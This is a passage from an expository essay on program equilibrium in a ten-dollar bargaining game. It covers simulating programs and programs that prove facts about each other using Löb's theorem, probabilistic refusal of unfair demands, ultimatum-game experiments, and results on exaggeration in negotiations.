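This involves many identical runs. If at least two of the programs set ε below one half, the average running time is infinite, even though the programs are certain to finish. Storing and reusing each result makes the average finite.

Cooper and colleagues prove that when these programs share a random sequence, they can sustain almost every outcome that text comparison can, for any number of players. They can reach any average payoffs that the players could produce by randomising jointly, as long as each player gets more than its threat point. In the ten-dollar game, this includes every split that gives both sides something, as well as wasteful outcomes such as three dollars each.

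Without a shared sequence of random numbers, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes. For example, they can't sustain three dollars each. Suppose Alice's program opens with three, answers three with three, and answers anything higher with ten. Bob submits a program that demands seven one time in eight and three otherwise. When Alice's program runs Bob's, that run draws its own random numbers, so its result is independent of what Bob's program demands in the real game. Ignoring ε, Alice therefore demands three in seven plays out of eight, and Bob averages 7/8 × (7/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 7), or about $3.06, which is six cents more than he would get by always demanding three. Alice has no harsher punishment than demanding ten, and a condition that Cooper and colleagues prove necessary rules out three dollars each for this whole family of programs. With a shared sequence, Alice's program can punish any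 opponent that uses private random numbers.

This limit hardly matters with two players and ten dollars, because nobody wants three dollars each and fixed demands already make every exact split stable. It can matter with more players. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get ten each if they all cooperate. A single pirate who grabs gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them have hired a lawyer, in which case everyone gets nine. If the pirates' programs randomise separately, the two honest pirates often fail to hire lawyers at the same time, and the third can average more than 10.6 pieces by grabbing three quarters of the time. Programs that compare texts can sustain ten pieces each without shared randomness, but Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot.

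### Proving what the other program will do

The second method looks for a proof about the other program instead of running it:

```
def proving(other):
    if proof_exists("other demands at most 5 from me"):
        return 5
    return 10
```

The function `proof_exists` searches for a proof in a formal system that can express statements about what any program does, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. According to Oesterheld, the idea goes back to unpublished work by Slepnev, who also wrote Freaky Fairness. Barasz and colleagues published a version for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise.

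If the formal system proves only true statements, the proving program demands five dollars only when its opponent demands five or less. It finds no such proof about the greedy program, so it demands ten and both get nothing. No opponent can get more than five dollars against it.

Two programs that each try to prove what the other will do seem to face the same endless regress as two yielding programs. Alice's program needs a proof about Bob's, but what Bob's program demands depends on whether it finds a proof about Alice's. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about the Prisoner's Dilemma version, and around 95% guessed that the proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

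In fact both searches succeed, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns any statement P and any formal system of the usual kind:

If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.

A consistent system of this kind can't prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P, because by Löb's theorem it could then prove every statement, including false ones. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

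To apply Löb's theorem, let P be the statement that Alice's and Bob's programs both demand five. If P has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other demands at most five, so both demand five and P is true. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it too. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof, so both programs find the proofs they need and demand five.

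The proof of Löb's theorem shows how this avoids the regress. For the two programs it goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence S that reads, "If S has a proof, both programs demand five." A sentence can refer to itself by much the same trick that lets a program contain its own text.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof and so prove that S has one. Combined with S itself, this gives a proof that both programs demand five.
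3. If there is a proof that both programs demand five, they find it and demand five.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish that if S has a proof, both programs demand five. But that is what S states, so these steps are a proof of S.
5. Since S has a proof, both programs demand five.

Barasz and colleagues proved that two such programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and are in equilibrium. The proof of cooperation carries over to dividing money, with "demands at most five" replacing "cooperates", because its logic doesn't involve payoffs. The equilibrium has to be checked separately, but it follows immediately because neither Alice nor Bob can get more than five dollars from a proving program. Their programs' texts may also differ, as long as each program's search can establish what the other does.

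### Proofs of limited length

No program can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that it found none. A usable version stops after checking every proof of up to k characters. If k is too small, the program rejects opponents that are obviously fair. With a limit of ten characters, it can't even prove that the equal-split program demands five, so it demands ten and both get nothing.

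Löb's theorem still holds, in a modified form, when proof length is limited. Critch and colleagues use a version about a statement P(k) that depends on the limit. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k above some value, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then, for every k above some threshold, the system can prove P(k), provided f(k) grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of k. One general proof covers all these values, and adapting it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so the result fits within the limit once k is large enough. Critch and colleagues use this to show that two copies of the proving program cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem applies to any suitable statement, including "both programs demand five". According to Oesterheld, the two programs don't need to have the same limit.

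In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the length-limited theorem and the cooperation of two copies in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of a proof that another proof is valid need only grow in proportion to the length of the original. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a weaker bound that they proved for a specific formal system. Their result is also about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but two copies of the money-splitting program can only demand five or ten, so the same argument applies with those demands in place of cooperating and defecting. The theorem guarantees that a large enough limit exists but doesn't give its value.

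Finding the proof can take far longer than checking it. Critch and colleagues describe a search that tries every string in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the program tries the strings. If both programs try the expected proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An author could also publish a proof alongside the program, so the other program would only have to check it. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two such programs, using the search methods of existing proof software, could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer. The more the two programs differ in design, the harder it is to prepare the right proof in advance.

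### Why the search should start at five

A program that demands ten if it can prove that the other program demands more than five, and otherwise demands five, seems more generous than the proving program. But two copies of it both demand ten. A proof that they demand more than five would make them do so, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues proved the equivalent result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove the other defects will both defect. In conversation with Oesterheld, Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the program's author has to choose one with a good outcome.

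With ten dollars there are many outcomes a program could look for. An ambitious author might start with the best one and work down:

```
def start_at_ten(other):
    for x in [10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5]:
        if proof_exists("other demands at most 10 - x from me"):
            return x
    return 10
```

The proving program amounts to the same search starting at five. The table shows what each program earns when proofs can be any length.

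| Opponent | Starting at ten earns | Starting at five earns |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 10 | 5 |
| Always demands three | 7 | 5 |
| Equal-split | 5 | 5 |
| Its own copy | 0 | 5 |
| The program in the other column | 0 | 0 |

A program that starts its proof search at a demand of ten dollars gets all the money when it faces the yielding program, again because of Löb's theorem. If it finds a proof that the yielding program will ask for nothing, it demands ten, and the yielding program then does ask for nothing. If the search starts at five, the same reasoning leads to an even split.

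Two copies that start at ten get nothing, even though both would settle for five. A copy demands five only if its searches for ten, nine, eight, seven and six have all failed. They will fail, because each looks for a proof of something false. But to prove that they fail, the proof system would have to prove that it never proves anything false, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So neither copy can prove that the other will demand five, and both fall back on demanding ten. A program that starts at five has the same problem with an opponent that starts at ten.

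A limit on proof length changes the details, since a system can in principle confirm that a limited search fails by checking every string, but that confirmation may itself be too long to fit within the limit. Critch and colleagues posed a similar open problem about a program that looks first for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and takes a third, more harmful action if it finds neither. The problem is difficult because the second search matters only if the first has failed.

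Having the program try to prove a different statement solves part of the problem. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". To divide money, the program would look for a proof of "if I demand x, the other demands at most 10 − x", starting at ten and working down. Two copies of this program get five dollars each. If they could prove the statement for ten, both would demand ten and the statement would be false, so no such proof exists. The same is true from nine down to six. At five the statement is trivial, because the two copies demand the same amount. But this program still gets nothing against the proving program, which can't prove that the earlier searches will fail.

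Taking ten dollars from a yielding program also carries a risk. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes an author who randomises between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate with the always-cooperating program. Bob could similarly submit the yielding program with probability y, and otherwise submit a program that first checks what Alice's program would demand from the yielding one. This second program demands ten if Alice's would demand more than five, and demands five otherwise. A program that starts at ten then earns 10y dollars on average, while the proving program gets five either way, so starting at ten earns more only if y is above one half.

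An author who expects to meet other proving programs should therefore start the search at five dollars. Starting at ten earns more only against opponents that ask for less than half or concede.

### Choosing between the two methods

The simulating and proving programs earn the same against most of the opponents considered so far. In this table, ε is 0.05 and the proving program's length limit is large enough.

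| Opponent | Simulating program earns | Proving program earns |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Always demands three | 6.90 | 5 |
| Equal-split | 5 | 5 |
| Yielding | 5 | 5 |
| Demands five, but too tangled to prove anything about | 5 | 0 |
| Its own copy | 5 | 5 |
| The program in the other column | 5 | 5 |

The two methods differ most against a fair opponent whose code is hard to analyse. To simulate a program, Alice only needs to be able to run it. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Against such an opponent, the proving program demands ten dollars and loses the five it could have had. A language model might judge the code instead, but unlike a proof, its judgement would not be guaranteed to be correct.

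Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this strictness. If many programs reward only opponents whose cooperation they can verify, programmers have a reason to write code that others can analyse. That incentive may be useful in a large population of programs that meet often, but in a single ten-dollar contest the opponent is already written, so the strictness only loses money.

A program can also look for proofs about probabilities. Critch and colleagues describe one that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. With a large enough search limit, two of these programs both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 90% when q is 95%. This allows for opponents that randomise, but it still requires a proof of the probability, which may be no easier to find for a neural network.

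Simulation has weaknesses too. If the opponent never finishes, neither does the program that runs it, whereas a proof search with a length limit always ends. And when a simulating program runs a proving one, it has to carry out the whole proof search, though only once, because the proving program doesn't run anything in return.

A program that uses one method can also cooperate with a program that uses the other. Oesterheld proved this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the simulating program copies whatever move it sees. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, the proving program cooperates, and the simulating program then copies it. Because of this, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. The simulating program also draws random digits, so the proof treats them as an input and covers the possible cases separately.

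The ten-dollar case is simpler because the proving program can only demand five or ten, and the simulating program answers both with five. This gives a short proof, without Löb's theorem, that the simulating program demands at most five. Each author gets five dollars and neither can gain by switching, so the mixed pair is also an equilibrium.

Oesterheld's result also covers PrudentBot and the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit opponents that cooperate unconditionally. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The simulating program fails the original version of the second test because it cooperates with probability ε whatever its opponent does. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the test so that PrudentBot only has to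 prove that the opponent would defect with at least a set probability, which is no higher than 1 − ε. With that change, any two of the four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. None of them cooperates with a program that compares texts.

To split the money, the two programmers also need compatible ideas of a fair share. Suppose Alice wants six dollars, so her program looks for a proof that Bob's will demand at most four. If Bob's program simulates hers and never demands less than five, no such proof exists, so Alice's program demands ten and both get nothing.

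## Answering an unfair offer by refusing some of the time

Suppose Alice's program runs Bob's and finds that it demands nine dollars. The equal-split, simulating and proving programs always refuse such a demand, so they get nothing. The yielding program takes the remaining dollar, which makes demanding nine worthwhile. Yudkowsky suggested that Alice accept a low offer some of the time, but not often enough for Bob to profit from making it.

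Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Ultimatum Game*, last updated in 2016, presents refusing unfair offers some of the time as an informal suggestion and says that nobody had formally derived a solution. Yudkowsky later retold the idea in the fictional work *planecrash*, where children divide twelve jellychips. Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) extended it to threats in general.

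### Deriving the acceptance rule

The rule is easiest to understand in the ultimatum game, with Bob as the proposer. If Alice accepts anything, Bob offers as little as he can. If she refuses everything under five dollars, she does well against a proposer who knows her policy and also thinks five dollars is fair. But if Bob's author calculated her fair share as $4.99, or rounded the wrong way, Alice refuses Bob's offer and gives up $4.99 over a difference of one cent.

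To find something better, let p be the probability that Alice accepts an offer of x dollars. Bob keeps 10 − x dollars if she accepts and gets nothing if she refuses, so he averages p × (10 − x). He could have had five dollars for certain by offering an even split. A low offer therefore leaves him worse off whenever

p < 5 / (10 − x)

Alice earns more from a low offer the more often she accepts it, so she accepts with a probability just below this limit. The table gives the values at the limit itself.

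| Bob offers | Alice accepts | Bob averages | Alice averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.3% | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 71.4% | 5.00 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 5.00 | 0.56 |

At the limit, where Alice accepts an offer of x dollars with probability 5/(10 − x), Bob averages five dollars however little he offers and has no reason to prefer the even split. Yudkowsky's version removes the tie by raising that probability to the power 1.01. A four-dollar offer then costs Bob about one cent on average compared with a fair one, and a one-dollar offer costs him about three cents. With an exponent of 1.5, Alice accepts one dollar only 41% of the time, and Bob averages $3.73 by offering it.

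Other rules also make five dollars Bob's best offer, but they waste more. A reader of Samin's post proposed accepting with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered, which is 40% for four dollars. Under that rule Alice accepts even a fair offer only half the time, so each side averages $2.50.

A commenter on the forum post *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder should settle for half, instead of accepting with a probability equal to the square of the fraction offered so that the proposer has to give up most of the money. If Alice did this, Bob's best reply would be to offer $6.67, but she would accept that only 44% of the time and average $2.96. She could avoid this waste by declaring nine dollars to be her fair share and accepting it every time. The derivation allows this because it works for any fair share, but Bob's response would stop her.

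### The mirror rule for a proposer

Suppose Alice's program refuses anything under nine dollars. Bob gets nothing from it unless he offers nine, but if he always does, every author has a reason to submit a program like hers. The same calculation as before has him offer nine with a probability just under 5/9, or about 55%. Alice then averages a little less than the five dollars she could have had by accepting an even split, and Bob averages about 55 cents.

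Her average depends on what he offers the rest of the time. If he offers $5, and her program turns out to accept it, she averages $7.20. *Ultimatum Game* mentions another version, in which the proposer offers $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. Even a program that accepted both offers would average only $5.

The entry limits this advice to opponents that somebody designed, so a farmer, for example, shouldn't refuse a harvest because the field yields an unfair amount of grain. Samin applies the rule to opponents that behave like stones, with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. When a reader objected that any sensible driver swerves to avoid a rolling boulder, Samin agreed, as long as swerving doesn't cause anyone to send more boulders.

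### The rule as a program

In the demand game neither side makes an offer, but a demand for d dollars leaves 10 − d for the other player. The rule for responders and the rule for proposers then become the same: accept a demand for more than five dollars with a probability just under 5/d. Alice can build this into the simulating program, which avoids endless simulation by sometimes demanding five without looking:

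```
def part_refusing(other):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return 5
    demand = run(other, my_source)
    if demand > 5 and random() > (5 / demand) ** 1.01:
        return 5
    return 10 - demand
```

This program treats an opponent that asks for five dollars or less the same way the simulating program does, and two copies of it get five dollars each. Against the greedy program, the simulating program gets nothing, while this one gets a dollar about 52% of the time. The greedy program's author then gets $4.72 on average.

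No opponent can average more than five dollars against Alice's program. Bob gets d dollars, where d is more than five, only if his program demands at least d when Alice's program runs it, and her program then randomly accepts that demand. The chance of both is less than 5/d, so he averages less than five dollars. Two copies of Alice's program therefore form a program equilibrium.

This argument works only if Bob can't see the draw in advance and Alice can't repeat it. If Bob could see it, he would demand nine only when Alice was about to accept it and five at all other times, and he would average about $7.10. Alice would want to repeat the draw if it told her to refuse, because once a low offer has arrived she would rather accept it. An operator can prevent both problems by supplying the random numbers after collecting both programs. Without such an operator, Alice can publish the hash of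 a secret random seed beforehand and reveal the seed afterwards. Bob should contribute a random number too, so that she can't pick a seed she likes.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-person account of trying the rule at work. Before a performance review, the employee told a manager how likely they were to stay after each possible rating: 100% after the top one, 90% after an average one, 70% after a poor one, and 50% if put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up six, and the employee stayed. The manager never saw the roll. The employee had offered to use a hashed seed, but the company didn't think it necessary.

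### When some opponents are soft

So far Bob has known which acceptance rule he faces. If he can't tell, he responds to the average opponent, and a few soft ones can make low offers pay. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, Alice accepts three dollars 70% of the time. Bob keeps seven when she accepts, so he averages $4.90 and does better to offer five. But some other responders accept three dollars 90% of the time, and from them he averages $6.30. If s is the fraction of soft responders, offering three pays more than offering five when

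4.90 × (1 − s) + 6.30 × s > 5

This holds when s is above 1/14. Alice then receives three-dollar offers even though her own rule would deter them if Bob could recognise her.

If a rule makes unfair offers only slightly unprofitable, a few soft responders can make them profitable again. With the exponent of 1.01, a three-dollar offer costs Bob less than two cents on average, so it becomes profitable if one responder in 78 is soft. With an exponent of 1.5, more than 37% of responders would have to be soft. The higher exponent costs Alice an average of 33 cents each time someone offers her three dollars anyway, because she accepts 60% of the time instead of 71%. If more than about 79% of responders are soft, she can't deter three-dollar offers even by refusing all of them.

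An experiment by Winter and Zamir (1997) shows that people offer less when some responders readily accept low offers. *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Zamir, 2000) describes the experiment, in which real players repeatedly divided 100 points with randomly chosen partners, some of which were computer programs. In one session, six real responders were joined by four programs that accepted anything above a threshold of 23 to 26 points. The average offer from real proposers fell from 47 points in the first ten rounds to 32 in the last ten. In a session of the same size without programs, it rose from 39 to 40. The programs that accepted low offers may not explain the whole drop, because other programs offered the real responders 23 to 26 points, which may have taught them to accept less.

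Some language models could also be soft responders. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, found that some models behave much like a player who cares only about money, which for a responder means accepting any positive offer. Other models behave more like people.

Reading code removes much of this problem. If Bob's program can read Alice's, it can demand seven dollars from a soft opponent but only five from her. She needs a wider margin only against opponents that can't read her code, don't trust it, or fixed their demands before seeing it.

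### How often people refuse

People refuse very low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. *Ultimatum Game* compares the rule with acceptance rates from a paper it doesn't name in the text. The figures match the second study in Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*. In that study, 306 students at a Californian university each responded to twenty offers, four at each whole-dollar amount from one to five. The researchers paid some of the students, chosen at random, according to their decisions.

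*Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* gives rates for another sample, averaged over rounds that differed in which player had contributed more of the money. The table shows both sets of rates and what a proposer with ten dollars would earn on average.

| Offer | Californian students accept | Proposer averages | Paranoia study participants accept | Proposer averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
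| 5 | 96% | 4.80 | 99% | 4.94 |
| 4 | 79% | 4.74 | 81% | 4.88 |
| 3 | 45% | 3.15 | 58% | 4.08 |
| 2 | 27% | 2.16 | 38% | 3.06 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.80 | 27% | 2.46 |

Both groups accept four dollars at close to the rule's rate of 83%, and the proposer loses less than ten cents by offering four dollars instead of five. People refuse lower offers much more often than the rule does. A proposer who offers the Californian students one dollar earns $1.80 on average, compared with almost $5 under the rule.

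These rates depend heavily on the setting, so an author whose program will face people can't apply one table of rates everywhere. In their first study, Calvillo and Burgeno showed 184 students from the same pool a single offer of two dollars, and 54% accepted it, twice the rate in the second study. Acceptance also depends on who earned the money. In *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia*, participants accepted 69% of offers when the other player had contributed more and 52% when both had contributed equally. *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma* found a difference in the same direction. Populations also differ. According to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30%.

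Proposers seem to learn what their responders will accept. Zamir reports a 1991 experiment in four countries in which players divided 1,000 points over ten rounds. In the United States, proposers offered 300 points 15 times, and responders accepted only four of those offers, so offering 300 earned a proposer about 187 points on average. By the last round, the most common offer in the United States and Yugoslavia was 500, which also earned proposers the most. In Israel, the most common and most profitable offer was 400. In Japan, 400 and 450 were equally common, and 450 earned the most.

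*Ultimatum Game* suggests that people's harshness may make sense when many responders are soft, since a gentle rule wouldn't deter proposers who hope to meet a soft responder. People seem to decide by instinct rather than calculation, because students who did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers accepted slightly more offers in both of Calvillo and Burgeno's studies. Yudkowsky's explanation could still be right, since the entry allows that evolution might have produced the habit. But the habit doesn't deter every low offer. The entry estimates from a graph in the second study that the best scorers accepted four dollars 92% of the time. A proposer facing only them would average $5.52 by offering four and $4.95 by offering five.

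### Opponents who don't know the rule or can't respond to it

Refusing can't deter a proposer who doesn't know that Alice refuses, and in the usual experiment the two players can't communicate. Programs that read each other's code avoid this problem, but a proposer could still commit to an offer first. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined telling a proposer about the rule and hearing that the proposer had already locked in an offer of 20%. Refusing can't change that offer, so the responder seems to have nothing to gain by it.

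Samin answers that Alice should accept a given offer with the same probability no matter when or how the other side committed to it, because opponents would commit early if that got them better terms. This argument applies to authors who are still deciding which program to submit. But against a greedy program that is already written, the rule costs Alice about 44 cents, because she gets an average of 56 cents instead of the dollar she would get by always accepting.

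The rule is worth this cost if enough opponents adapt. Suppose some opponents demand nine dollars whatever she does, and the rest demand nine if she always yields but five if she follows the rule. The rule costs her 44 cents against each fixed opponent and gains her four dollars against each one that adapts, so it earns more than yielding if more than one opponent in ten adapts. A firm refusal costs her a full dollar against each fixed opponent, so it earns more than yielding only if more than one in five adapts.

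### Opponents whose preferences are unknown

The limit of 5/(10 − x) assumes that Bob cares only about his average winnings. If he values money by its square root, he dislikes gambling, and Alice could accept a nine-dollar demand up to 74.5% of the time without making it more attractive to him than an even split. But if he only pretends to be cautious and she believes him, he averages $6.71. If he enjoys gambling, a 55% chance of nine dollars may appeal to him more than five for certain, so Alice may need to accept less often.

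How often Alice has to refuse also depends on how much the other side loses in a clash. Samin's example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Say a fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and a crash is worth −100. A driver can then swerve 97% of the time and still leave an aggressive opponent with less than 2 on average. When Alice and Bob split ten dollars, a clash costs Bob only the money he might have won, so Alice has to refuse much more often.

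If Alice knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin advises her never to give in to a threat. If she knows a little, she should give in only at a rate she is sure won't reward the threat. In a ten-dollar contest, a program can measure both sides' payoffs in dollars and ignore any claim the opponent makes about its attitude to risk. The exception is an opponent that likes to gamble, and a larger exponent offers some protection against it.

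### Whether a firm refusal would do as well

If the proposer reads Alice's rule and maximises its average winnings, Alice earns as much by refusing unfair offers at random as by always refusing them, because the proposer offers five dollars either way. The commenter who raised this point added that random acceptance gives over-optimistic proposers an excuse to risk an unfair offer.

The choice therefore depends on who makes low offers. Suppose some proposers would offer four dollars under either rule, perhaps because they think it fair. Alice averages $3.33 from each of them if she accepts at random and gets nothing if she always refuses. Others would offer five if she always refused four, but would risk offering four if she accepted at random, which costs her an average of $1.67 each. Accepting at random is better unless the second group is more than twice as large as the first.

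The trade-off is much worse for one-dollar offers. Accepting them at random gains Alice an average of 56 cents from a proposer who would have offered one dollar anyway, but loses her an average of $4.44 if it tempts a gambler who would otherwise have offered five. One such gambler for every eight proposers of the first kind cancels the benefit. An author who expects some gamblers could therefore accept four dollars about 83% of the time and always refuse one dollar. Honest disagreement is also a much more plausible explanation for an offer of four than for an offer of one.

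### When the other side can offer again

The rule can fail if Bob may make another offer after a refusal. If Alice judges each offer separately, he can start at one dollar and work upwards, getting another chance at an unfair split with each offer. One reader suggested that Alice refuse every later offer that is less than fair. But Bob could then offer one dollar first and five dollars if she refuses. Since she accepts the first offer about 55% of the time, he averages about $7.20.

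A commenter on Samin's post recommended refusing such an opponent's first offer every time, explaining the rule, and using random acceptance only for an offer that is truly final. The reader wasn't convinced that this covers every case. Bob might improve his offer because he has learned, for example, that his alternative is worth less than he thought, and Alice can't always tell this from a tactic. The question doesn't arise in the demand game, where each program names its amount once, but an author should settle it before using the rule in a contest with several rounds.

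### Whether other authors would go along

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni considers the advice to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that this would solve the bargaining problem only if nearly every capable agent adopted it or if the others chose their best reply to it. Neither is certain. Alice doesn't choose her rule as a reply to Bob's, because she doesn't want him to exploit her. Bob may choose his rule without regard to hers for the same reason, and demand nine dollars because he expects most opponents to give way.

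Experience may not lead all agents to the same rule, because which rule works best depends on the opponents an agent has met. A commenter under Samin's post saw the same problem with threats, since the threatener and the target each gain by ignoring the other's policy. Some considerations favour the target, such as the possibility that targets will cooperate with one another, but others favour the threatener.

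Alice's rule still limits what Bob can gain even if nobody else adopts it. A greedy program averages less than five dollars against her, so its author would have done better with an even split. But her own income depends on whether authors like Bob respond to that incentive. If he submits the greedy program anyway, she averages about 55 cents and the two of them waste almost half the money. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. He argues, though, that agents whose values differ greatly from people's might still find them worth the risk.

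## When the two programs disagree about what is fair

Two programs can fail to reach a deal even if neither author wants to exploit the other. Suppose Alice thinks a fair split is five dollars each, while Bob thinks it is four for her and six for him. If each program demands what its author considers fair, the demands total eleven dollars, one more than is available, and both authors get nothing.

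If Alice's program avoids the clash by giving way to anyone with a different idea of fairness, other authors have a reason to adopt one. If her program instead refuses his demand at random, just often enough that he gains nothing by making it, they lose an average of about $1.67 between them. Other methods lose less, but any method that takes both views into account must either lose some money or reward exaggeration.

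### Why a rule that wastes nothing rewards exaggeration

The obvious compromise is to split the disputed dollar, which gives Alice $4.50 and Bob $5.50. But if Bob said eight dollars was his fair share, the same rule would give him $6.50, so he gains fifty cents for every extra dollar he claims.

A cleverer formula can't fix this. Suppose a rule always hands out the full ten dollars and neither program can gain by misstating its view of what is fair. Bob's share can't depend on his own claim, or he would make whichever claim paid him most. Alice's share can't depend on her claim for the same reason, and since Bob gets whatever Alice doesn't, his share can't depend on her claim either. The rule therefore has to give the same split whatever they claim, and they disagree about what that split should be.

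Stuart Armstrong proved a related result about rules that choose an outcome based on how much each side says it values each option. The proof, in the post *in the pareto world liars prosper*, assumes that the rule always picks an efficient outcome and treats the two sides equally when their reported positions are the same. The rule may also pick a lottery between options. The table restates Armstrong's two cases in dollars, with the value to Alice first and the value to Bob second.

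| Option | True values, case 1 | True values, case 2 | Reported values after a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Q | 9.50, 9.50 | 6, 4 | 9.50, 4 |
| R | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| S | 6, 6 | 4, 6 | 6, 6 |
| T | 5.50, 5.50 | 5.50, 5.50 | 5.50, 5.50 |

If both sides are honest, the rule has to choose Q in the first case, which gives them $9.50 each, and T in the second, which gives them $5.50 each. But if Bob understates the value of Q in the first case, and Alice overstates the values of Q and S in the second, the reports are the same in both cases, so the rule must choose the same outcome.

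Given those reports, only two kinds of outcome are efficient: a lottery that gives P some chance and Q the rest, or Q, R or a lottery between them. In the first case, the first kind gives Bob a true expected payoff between $9.50 and $10, so he gains by lying. In the second case, the second kind is worth at least $6 to Alice, so she gains by lying. Whichever kind the rule chooses, one of the two lies therefore succeeds.

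If the two sides are willing to give up efficiency, they can remove the incentive to lie by tossing a coin and letting the winner pick the outcome. In the first case, the winner takes $10 and leaves the other with nothing, so each side averages $5 instead of $9.50. When the players are dividing ten dollars and care only about average winnings, the coin toss wastes nothing, but it gives each side an average of $5, which Alice considers fair and Bob does not.

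*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) showed that under Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's, someone who knows everyone's preferences and lies about their own can obtain any available outcome that both sides truly prefer to disagreement. Bob could claim that the only split he prefers to no deal is nine dollars for himself and one for Alice. If Alice makes the same kind of claim in her own favour, no acceptable split remains and they both get nothing.

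In a later post, *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extended the argument to every rule based on the two sides' preferences and the disagreement outcome. The liar can choose any outcome that the rule would produce for some possible partner. Armstrong suspected that only variants of the coin toss remove the incentive to lie, and pointed out that they lose much of the gain from a deal. The defences Armstrong listed include inspecting the other side's code to find out what it really values.

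That defence is not much help here, because code that names six dollars as Bob's fair share doesn't show whether he believes it. To discourage Bob from exaggerating, Alice's program has to make it cost him money.

### Accepting less only if the other side also gets less

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that an agent may accept a deal it considers unfair to itself only if the other side also gets less than the agent thinks fair.

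Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds. If both players cooperate throughout, each scores 12, and if both defect throughout, each scores 8. Suppose one player thinks 12 each is fair, while the other wants 11 for the first player and 13 for itself. If the first player accepts this, others have a reason to shift their ideas of fairness too. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other player, because the other player then gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to 12 each. Both still do better than by defecting throughout.

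To split ten dollars this way, each program needs a list of deals it would accept. Alice's list starts at five dollars each. From there, Bob's payoff falls by ten cents for every dollar she gives up. Bob's list starts at four dollars for Alice and six for him, and her payoff falls by ten cents for every dollar he gives up. In this table, Alice's payoff comes first.

| Alice's list | Bob's list |
|---|---|
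| 5.00, 5.00 | 4.00, 6.00 |
| 4.50, 4.95 | 3.95, 5.50 |
| 4.00, 4.90 | 3.90, 5.00 |
| 3.89, 4.89 | 3.89, 4.89 |

If Alice gets a dollars and Bob gets b, the lists meet where both of these equations hold:

b = 5 − 0.1 × (5 − a)

a = 4 − 0.1 × (6 − b)

The solution is about $3.89 for Alice and $4.89 for Bob. They leave $1.22 unclaimed, which is 45 cents less than they lose on average when Alice refuses at random.

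Bob doesn't gain by exaggerating. If he claimed seven dollars as his fair share instead of six, the lists would meet at $2.78 for Alice and $4.78 for him. Each extra dollar he claims costs him about 11 cents and her $1.11. If he adopted her view of what is fair, he would get five dollars.

Alice would likewise get $4 instead of $3.89 by adopting Bob's view. Either author would gain 11 cents by switching to the other's idea of fairness, so the two programs are not in equilibrium. Yudkowsky intended the rule to reward moderation in this way. But authors who expect moderate opponents may be tempted to insist on more.

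Exaggerating is more tempting when more opponents are soft, meaning that they accept whatever split the other side calls fair. If Bob claims six dollars instead of five, he gains a dollar against each soft opponent and loses 11 cents against each opponent like Alice, so he gains on average if more than 10% of opponents are soft. Yudkowsky made the same point in the discussion under the post, where he said the cut has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make exaggeration worthwhile.

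If both programs exaggerate, they lose almost all of the ten dollars. For example, two programs that each claim nine dollars and use the ten-cent cut end up with about 11 cents each.

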